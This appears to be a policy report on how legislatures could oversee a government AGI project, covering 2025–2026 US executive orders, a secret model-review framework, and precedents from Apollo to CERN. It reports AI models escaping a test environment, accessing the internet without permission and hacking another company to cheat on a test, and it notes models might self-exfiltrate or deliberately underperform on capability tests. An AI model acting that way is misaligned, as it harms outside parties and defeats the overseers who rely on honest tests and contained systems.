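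A single act of sabotage could also erase the gain. If it closed the main site for six months, the delay would be three times as long as the added lead in the middle case.

### What the lead is for, and who checks the system

A longer lead makes people safer only if the project uses it for something other than going faster. Forethought thinks the best use would be to slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work would be most valuable. A government could also use the time to negotiate limits with China. If the project were secret, few outsiders would know whether it had used the extra months to run safety tests or to train a larger model.

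Some security measures also help with safety. A model that tried to copy itself out of a data center would face many of the same barriers as a foreign spy, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. So demanding that a project open its weights in the name of safety would be a mistake.

Keeping test results and accidents secret makes it harder for outsiders to respond to dangers. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into another company's systems. They did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and no human had told them to. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes it as the first publicly known incident of this kind. Because OpenAI disclosed it, other developers could check their own test environments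 and legislators could ask questions. If a secret project had caused the incident, the hacked company might have noticed the intrusion without ever learning that an AI had done it.

A secret project could replace part of this with warnings inside the government. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, the system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Her version would alert the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors when a model showed a dangerous ability.

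But a fast warning is useful only if someone recognizes the danger, and she admits that the science of testing AI models is still young. Staff who all use the same tests can miss the same problem. An acknowledged project could bring in cleared testers from universities and rival companies, let them examine the model inside the secure site, and publish their findings without revealing how to build the model.

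## 2025–2026: what the US government has done, and what it has kept secret

The US government has not announced a project to build AGI, but two of its recent programs resemble parts of one. The first, from November 2025, is a large public effort to use AI in science, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project. The second, from June 2026, is a review of private companies' most capable models, and the government has kept most of the review's rules secret.

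### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He directed the Energy Department, whose laboratories grew out of that project, to build a platform combining federal supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models trained on that data. AI agents would propose and test hypotheses, and robotic laboratories would run some of the experiments. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem.

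The energy secretary is responsible for the mission, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. The department named Darío Gil, its under secretary for science, as director.

The order provided no money and relied on what Congress appropriated. In January 2026 Congress passed the department's appropriations for the year. Members could know about the mission when they voted, unlike most members in 1944. But they were voting on the whole department's budget, and the order requires yearly progress reports only to the president.

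The order creating the Genesis Mission sets goals in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. It does not mention AGI, and the mission is not a national AGI project. Classification rules apply to parts of the platform because the department's weapons laboratories take part, but the mission's existence and purpose have been public from the first day.

### Executive Order 14409

The government has been much more secretive about its review of private models. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft, which would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days before their wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

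The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The process would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.

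The second was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building was covered, and could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials would help choose these partners. Press accounts usually describe the period as 30 days before public release, but under the order the government could have a model for longer than that before the public does.

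The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. It adds that the order relies on existing appropriations, which left unclear how agencies would pay for some of the new work. So the president created the review without a new law or a specific vote on its funding.

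### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department used an export-control power that no one had previously used to control access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the framework.

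The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to partners vetted by the government, at the government's request.

Critics on the right and the left concluded that the review was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both called it a de facto licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, described it as "soft compliance" and said that a company had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a security risk in its model, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for a Chinese business news service.

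This fairly describes the pressure on companies in June, though the export controls were separate from the framework, which did not yet exist. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system with no plausible basis in a statute. A request that a company accepts because it fears an export order is harder to challenge in court.

### A finished framework that outsiders could not read

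On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The order had classified the testing process but not the framework, which many people expected to see. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

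The next day, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House and told them it would stay private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported beforehand that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details. This is consistent with the Axios report if the final text differed from the draft. Officials also told the companies they planned a public event to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

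Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. It doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Several officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

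The sources also said that "employees" would have limited access to the model during those 30 days. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the rule could restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many earlier AI regulation proposals overlooked. The word could also mean government employees. The published text would presumably settle the question.

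| Part of the review | Did the June order classify it? | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and general purpose | No | The order is public |
| Cyber tests and threshold | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Text of the framework | No | Fragments from anonymous sources |
| Trusted partners | No | No official list of names or selection criteria |
| Legal basis | No | The government has named no statute |

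### The case for secrecy, and the complaints

The government has good reasons to classify the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them, or to score just below the threshold and escape review. A detailed list of hacking tasks could also show attackers which weaknesses the NSA worries about most. The order partly weakens the protection against gaming by letting officials share assessments with developers, who are best placed to game the tests, though sharing a result reveals less than publishing the whole test.

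There are also reasons for some secrecy. A hospital or power company publicly known to have early access to a powerful hacking model would be an attractive target for thieves. And companies might not hand over an unreleased model unless officials promised to protect their trade secrets.

None of this explains why the public cannot read the procedure. Knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how a company can appeal would not help anyone pass a cyber test. The main critics accept this distinction between the procedure and the tests. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks. On September 9, more than 25 organizations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework, but accepted that he might have good reasons to withhold some portions. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation posted their letter (ARI, 2026).

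Smaller companies complain that the framework's secrecy puts them at a disadvantage. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller companies and open-source developers out of the August briefings. A small firm might not volunteer for a review whose terms it could not read, and its customers might then prefer a larger rival's "government-approved" model. However, firms outside the framework also avoid its burdens.

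Independent researchers cannot tell whether the review checks new models for the dangerous behavior they have found in earlier ones. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on the July incident in which its models escaped a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research had examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that some 700 AI agents took part in the attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the framework had no public standard for reporting such incidents.

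The White House published some of its arrangements with the companies. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent audits in late September. But the companies' public commitment does not show how the government decides which models to hold back.

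### Seven pages, withheld in full

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Two weeks later, the White House science office released 132 pages. Nearly everything in them was blacked out except the names of two officials involved in the discussions, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

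The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four kinds of records, including the framework's text and its legal basis. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The government's index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The two sides had reached an agreement in the case in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

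The government cited three exemptions for those seven pages. One covers classified information, another covers material that a different law protects, and the third mainly covers internal deliberations and legal advice. The third is an odd one to cite for a finished document that officials had gone over with private companies.

The first is even stranger, because in August the White House official had seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. The seven pages might include the classified threshold, or officials might have classified the document later. The executive order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official directs it and the government has not already disclosed the information to the public. Neither possibility explains why officials could not release even one sentence.

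### Reviewing models is not building AGI

The government's secret review of private models is not evidence that it is secretly building AGI. The companies design the models, own the weights and sell access to the public. The government examines a model for a few weeks, and neither the order nor the leaked descriptions of the framework include an instruction for any agency to train one.

This case shows how secrecy can spread. The June order classified a test and a threshold, and within five months the government was also withholding the procedure around them. An AGI project would have many more secrets that deserved protection, and officials could cite those secrets to justify hiding its budget or rules of use.

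The episode also shows that companies can learn more than legislators do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft rules, while Protect Democracy's complaint says Congress had not seen the rules a month after they were finished. During that month, Congress was considering whether to extend a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. The June order had called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE, which depended on those protections. A senior official said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without them, but the administration had not published the clearinghouse's terms or list of participants.

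Still, the framework was only what David Pozen calls a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders knew it existed but didn't know its contents. Reporters could therefore ask for it by name, senators could write letters about it, and a nonprofit could sue.

### What Congress has tried

On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, sent the administration nine questions. They asked which officials make the decisions, under what legal authority, how a company can appeal, and whether outside experts can help with the tests. They warned that customers who could suddenly lose access to American models might switch to Chinese ones. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

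In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked for a closed briefing on the president's own use of AI chatbots and the military's use of AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They wanted to know about contracts, security safeguards and the preservation of records. As the senior minority members of their committees, they could not compel an answer.

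Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, and at a House hearing on December 2 they promised investigations starting in January. According to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, these would examine how AI companies secure their models during tests. The investigations could reveal something about the government's reviews, because the companies have seen the framework, but they would not necessarily reveal anything about the government's own AI work.

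### Would the new bills reach a government project?

Members of Congress have made three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Their main requirements apply to AI companies.

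The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Lori Trahan, argued in August that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. It would move review of private models to a more visible agency, but a Pentagon project would remain inside the national security agencies that worried Trahan.

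Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This would strongly constrain a company that needs to sell its models, but a secret government project might use its model inside one secure site for years. Unless the law treated that use as a release, the project would not need approval for it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to covering a secret project. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require the companies to disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously. The evaluators could find a dangerous model before its release, perhaps even one being built under a classified contract. But they would work for the executive branch, and the agency running a secret project could decide that they had no need to know about it. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months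 to start.

Some Republicans doubt that any such law could keep up with the technology. At the December hearing, Eric Burlison of Missouri said the technology would probably look entirely different by the time a new regulation took effect, and he wanted to see first where existing laws fall short. His concern about speed applies even more to a secret project, because Congress might not start writing a law until long after the project had begun. To make these bills cover the government's own models, members could add federal agencies and their contractors to the definition of a developer and require evaluators to send classified findings directly to congressional committees.

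## Publicly authorized alternatives, from Apollo to proposals for AI

None of the main AI bills before Congress would authorize a government AGI project or set disclosure requirements for one. But legislatures have voted for other large research projects by name, debated them for years and sometimes ended them.

### Apollo

On May 25, 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. He said it would cost $531 million in the first year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over the next five, and that it would be better not to start than to go halfway. In July a new law authorized $1.78 billion for all of NASA's work in fiscal year 1962, according to the JFK Library.

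Congress was enthusiastic about the Moon program for several years. In May 1962 the House approved NASA's next authorization, of about $3.7 billion, by 343 votes to 0. Senator William Proxmire tried to require more competitive bidding and to set up a commission on whether the program would leave the country short of scientists. He lost by 72 to 23 and 83 to 12, respectively, according to *Progress in Washington*. The House voted for another $5.18 billion in May 1965, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The First Major NASA Appropriation for the "Moonshot Program"*.

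Congress also used the budget to set limits on Apollo. In September 1963 Kennedy suggested at the United Nations that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together. That December Congress barred NASA from spending its appropriation on a joint landing with any other country without congressional consent. The ban may have been a mistake, but in 1944 most members of Congress had no chance to attach such a condition to the atomic bomb.

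The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. NASA's narrower figure was $19.4 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of US economic output in their most expensive year. Congress was therefore willing to knowingly pay for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

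Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Part of the decline was normal, because development costs more than production. But Congress also cut about $500 million from the $5.1 billion President Johnson requested for fiscal year 1968, mostly from later missions and other NASA programs. In August 1968 NASA limited production of the Saturn V Moon rocket to fifteen.

### The fire of 1967

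On January 27, 1967, a fire in an Apollo capsule killed three astronauts during a launch pad test. NASA set up a review board the same day, and six of its eight members worked for NASA. Senator Charles Percy and Representative Donald Rumsfeld objected to the lack of outside investigators, according to *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. The Senate space committee held its early hearings in private, and *Chariots for Apollo* reports that many journalists expected never to get the full story. The committee later published many of the closed sessions, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

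The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences judged the board's work thorough and objective. Its report, *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), explains that the capsule contained pure oxygen at higher than normal air pressure, and that officials had not classed the test as hazardous. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen, but years of successful tests and flights had apparently made everyone complacent, including the astronauts.

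Apollo's openness and six years of votes in Congress did not prevent the Apollo 1 fire. Openness helped more afterward, when NASA had to explain itself and list its corrections. NASA restricted flammable material in the capsule, began work on a quick-opening hatch, created a flight safety office independent of the program's managers, and promised not to fly a crew until the astronauts were satisfied. The first crewed flight, planned for February 1967, took place in October 1968. The Moon landing followed in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline.

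The inquiry also uncovered a report that NASA had not shared with Congress. In 1965, a team led by Samuel Phillips, Apollo's program director, had criticized the management of North American Aviation, which built the capsule. The committee accepted that the problems in the Phillips report had not caused the fire, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center describes the report as proof that NASA had failed in its legal duty to keep Congress fully informed. The committee told NASA to put safety ahead of target dates and to tell Congress about significant problems. Officials can still hide bad news about a project that is publicly acknowledged, so the law creating such a project should require that critical internal reviews go to its overseers automatically.

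### A collider, a genome and a treaty

In 1993 Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas in a ring 54 miles around. President Reagan had approved it in 1987, when the Energy Department expected it to cost $4.4 billion. By 1993 estimates had reached about $11 billion, and Congress's auditors reported that the project was over budget and behind schedule. The House voted 280 to 150 in June to end it, but the Senate voted 57 to 42 to keep it. In October the House voted against it again, 282 to 143, and the Senate then agreed to end it. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

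Legislators could see the original estimate, the new one and the auditors' criticism, which is more than members of Parliament could see during the Chevaline missile upgrade. But a public project can lose its funding for reasons that have little to do with its merits. Besides the physics, legislators were considering a large federal deficit, the end of the Cold War, the fact that most of the jobs were in Texas, and smaller contributions from other countries than the department had hoped for.

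The Human Genome Project began in 1990, with a plan to spend $3 billion over 15 years, and finished in 2003. In 1996 its main laboratories agreed to publish longer stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours of assembling them. This helped researchers everywhere and also Celera, a company that began competing with the project in 1998 and used its public data. The competition probably sped up the public project, but a government that feared a rival's AGI would not want to help that rival by sharing its data.

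The genome project also reserved money for research on ethics, law and social effects. A 1993 law required the National Institutes of Health, one of the two agencies in charge, to set aside at least 5% of its genome budget for this research. The researchers had no authority over the project or over policy. Congress did not ban genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, five years after the project ended. An AGI project could use a similar fund to pay outside critics, but it would also need someone with the power to act on what they found.

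CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a more stable arrangement. Twelve states signed its founding treaty in 1953. Each member has one vote on its council, and richer members pay more. The treaty excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results available. Because governments have made a continuing commitment, CERN does not depend on an annual vote in any one parliament, but its decisions can still be slow. In 1994 Germany and Britain held up approval of the Large Hadron Collider for about six months in a dispute over who would pay. The collider started up in 2008, and in 2012 experiments there found the Higgs boson, which physicists had hoped to find with the American collider.

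Congress could stop the Super Collider easily because it voted on the money every year, but those yearly votes also made the project a risky partner for foreign governments. CERN's members gave their laboratory more certainty, but each parliament has less control over it. Public votes don't necessarily make a project slow, since Apollo took only eight years. Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing. Artemis, the current American Moon program, dates from a 2017 directive and has received money much more slowly (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*).

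### Open designs for AI

Several proposals for AI borrow from these projects. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues for an Apollo-style program. Some researchers and politicians have called for a "CERN for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) bases its proposal on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications system.

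| Design | Who authorizes it | What stays secret | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style program | Presumably Congress, by appropriating the money | Unclear, though models would need protection from theft | No named overseer and too many goals |
| CERN for AI | Member states, by treaty | Almost nothing, if it kept CERN's rules | Publishing its results could give away dangerous models |
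| Belfield's partnership | The governments that join, with money from their legislatures | Weights and technical methods | Allies could object or leave, but probably not vote |
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Member governments, by treaty | Weights, divided among the founders | The United States might seize the project once it worked |

Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's former chief AI officer, argue that secret, centralized development would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. Their proposed program would fund AI education, civilian uses, safety research, shared data and power plants, among other things. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program for science, already does some of this.

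They do not say who would supervise the program. It may also resemble Apollo less than they suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that Apollo had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Federal energy research after 1973 had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and it depended on private buyers. An AI program with seven aims is closer to the energy research. Congress would also find it harder to judge whether AI had spread usefully through the economy than whether astronauts had landed on the Moon.

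People use "CERN for AI" to mean different things. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied the phrase to a public-private plan for large AI data centers. Others mean a treaty organization with its own researchers. Either kind could do useful work on safety or medicine. If such an organization trained a frontier model, it would have to choose between publishing the weights, as CERN publishes its results, and protecting them from theft. It could still publish its safety results if it kept the weights secret, but it would need the guards and vetting that CERN's founders wanted to avoid.

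Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks an allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The allied project would start with a pilot and expand only if each stage went well, much as CERN has built successively larger accelerators. He expects a decision on whether to build the next computing cluster every one to two years. The clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would run security.

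He thinks allies would restrain the project because each could withdraw its money, chips or researchers. That is plausible at the beginning. But he also suggests that the best chips could later go only to the partnership, which would absorb the remaining private and national projects. An ally that left then would have no other project to join, and the United States might no longer need its contributions.

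Forethought's proposal would give allies more formal power. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of at least five others. It could still block any major decision, because the other members together would have only 48% of the votes.

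The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would forbid the project to make its AI loyal to one country or person. The founding countries would also have physical safeguards: half the data centers would be outside the United States, each country's leaders could shut down all the data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. The author concedes that the United States might not accept shared kill switches. He also became more hesitant about an international project after first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve the problem of giving AI the right goals.

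The real Intelsat is an encouraging precedent in that the United States accepted limits on its control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States started with 60.1% of the votes in 1964 but needed some European support for important decisions. It had also agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, and these capped its share at 40% from 1973. But a large share in an AGI project might help the United States defy its partners, which a large share in a satellite network could not do.

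Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if AI improved very fast, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. A private company would be the least likely to do so, since its own government could step in. The paper still prefers a government project, provided that several democracies share control and the arrangement is temporary.

All these international designs give power to more governments, but not necessarily to more legislators. Ministers or officials would represent each country, and a parliament that disliked a decision might have no choice except to withdraw its country from the project. Legislatures could partly solve this problem by setting policy before negotiations begin. Congress did so for Intelsat by passing the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, and American diplomats then carried out that policy. Roosevelt, by contrast,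 made his secret 1943 nuclear agreement with Churchill without any such act of Congress.

### An acknowledged project with classified details

A government could also announce an AGI project while keeping its weights, methods and defenses secret. The authorizing law would state that the aim is AGI, cap the project's funding and expire on a fixed date. It should also ban other agencies from training comparable models without a separate vote of the legislature, because otherwise the public project could be used to hide a secret one.

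The Atomic Energy Commission began with a permanent authorization. Congress later required it to get approval for new construction, and from 1963 for everything it did, according to the Congressional Research Service. For AGI, a law that lasted a year or two would be more suitable than an open-ended one, but Congress would need to specify what happens if it lets the law lapse. The sensible rule would be for the project to keep guarding the weights and finish any safety tests, but stop training and start no new uses.

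Expiry dates are useful only if members of Congress know what they are renewing. In 2011 Congress extended the part of the Patriot Act that the government was using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The House Intelligence Committee had not given other House members a document describing the collection. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the program in 2013, the next expiry date forced Congress to debate it, and in 2015 Congress ended bulk collection under that law.

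The government could publish the project's total budget with little risk to security, since a rival can already estimate the size of its data centers. The total would be more useful if published with the original estimate and the amount of any private funding. Legislators were able to cancel the Super Collider partly because they could see how far its price had risen, which they could not have seen from a single figure for the current year.

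Members would also need technical help from people outside the project. Congress could create a joint committee, as it did for atomic energy. That committee often borrowed staff from the executive branch, which blurred the line between the two. A new committee should employ its own engineers with security clearances and give them access to the model weights, training records and logs. It should also include members who control appropriations, because the atomic energy committee had good relations with Senate appropriators but "stormy" relations with those in the House.

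Congress has obtained independent technical analysis of a secret program before. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that Congress ran until 1995, studied President Reagan's planned missile defenses. In 1988 it published an unclassified report warning that the software could fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. Congress could set up a similar agency with a few dozen people, though it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

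Congress would have the most influence if the project needed a vote of approval before crossing set thresholds of computing power or capability. This requirement should survive the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes, because an unapproved project would stop for lack of authority and money, not because a committee had vetoed it. Congress could also commit to a quick yes-or-no vote, as it has for trade agreements, so that a few opponents could not delay the project for months by doing nothing.

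Computing power is easy to measure, but a limit on it goes out of date. If methods keep improving at the pace of 2012 to 2023, then after two years the same limit will allow a model that would previously have needed eight times as much computing power. The committee's engineers could be required to recommend a lower limit every few months. Testing for dangerous abilities would be more relevant than measuring computing power, but a model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

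The public rules for using the AI could specify who may give it orders, ban its use against domestic opponents, and require it to refuse orders to defy an election or a court. They would have to include the government's legal interpretations. The phone-records program relied on a secret interpretation of a public law, so citizens could read the law without learning what the government thought it allowed. Inspectors would then check the logs of what people had asked the AI to do against the published rules.

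Employees should be able to take a concern directly to the joint committee's staff, without waiting for an inspector general or their agency head to pass it on. The law should protect someone who reports a serious danger even if nobody has broken a rule. In 1967, for example, NASA officials followed their own mistaken definition of a hazardous test.

### Would debate alert rivals?

The Soviet Union could watch all of Apollo's main decisions. In August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, the Soviet leadership formally approved its own program to land a man on the Moon. It kept the program secret and never landed anyone. Public debate did not prevent the United States from winning, though better funding and organization probably mattered more than openness. The United States also wanted the world to watch Apollo, whereas a government would not want the world to watch every part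 of an AGI project.

More seriously, votes on capability thresholds would reveal the project's progress. If Congress suddenly met to approve a much stronger model, China could infer that the previous model had worked, and might then speed up its own work or try to sabotage the American project.

Congress could hide some of this by voting on a regular schedule, whether or not the project was ready for the next stage. Either chamber can meet in secret to discuss test results and then vote in public. China would still learn something, and the public would not hear all the reasons for the decision, but letting the president decide alone would be worse. Belfield adds that a shared project could reassure a rival, because it would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack.

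### Would the committee become an advocate?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became an advocate for the program it oversaw, and the congressional space committees were not much more detached. Even after the Apollo 1 fire, the Senate committee recommended that NASA keep to its schedule for the Moon landing. Its chairman was Clinton Anderson, who had fought the Atomic Energy Commission for information in the 1950s. Experience and access to secrets made members more effective but not necessarily more skeptical of the programs they oversaw.

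Congress could rotate the committee's members, give the minority party its own engineers, forbid committee staff to own shares in AI companies, and pay a separate group to argue against each expansion. Some of the experts it hired would still have friends in the industry or hope to work there again.

The Super Collider suggests another remedy. In 1993 the House Appropriations Committee included money for it in that year's spending bill, but the full House took the money out. Members who did not specialize in physics could overrule the specialists because the project's cost and the auditors' findings were public. An AGI committee could likewise have exclusive access to technical secrets without making the decision alone. It should have to give every member an unclassified summary, including any dissent, before a threshold vote.

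### Could a president ignore the conditions?

In October 1984 Congress barred the intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. White House staff kept the rebels supplied using private and foreign donations, and later profits from secret arms sales to Iran. Congress did not learn the full story until after a supply plane was shot down and a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in the fall of 1986.

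An AGI project could likewise get money from private investors or sales, not just from Congress. The conditions should therefore cover everything the project does, whoever pays for it. Penalties for officials would be worth including, but they may not deter much. Federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, but apparently nobody has ever been prosecuted for it.

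Suppliers might be harder for a president to bypass. A large training run needs chips, electricity and engineers from many companies. The law could forbid these companies to help with the next stage until they had seen public proof that Congress had approved it, and let courts punish those that went ahead. The government's treatment of Anthropic suggests that some companies would be afraid to refuse. But a company that refused could cite a statute, which would put it in a stronger position than relying only on its own contract terms. The rule would be difficult to apply to a secret project, because many suppliers would not know what they were helping to build.

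A domestic version of Forethought's plan could add some protection by dividing the encryption keys to the model's weights between the project and an independent board. Congress probably could not hold a key, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The president might try to dismiss the board's members, and whoever controlled the computers might be able to copy the model, because it normally has to be decrypted to run.

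None of these measures would reliably stop a president who was determined to break the law and had a system that could replace the engineers, officials and soldiers who might refuse to help. Congress would therefore need to hold its most important vote before the project built such a system, while the president still depended on those people.
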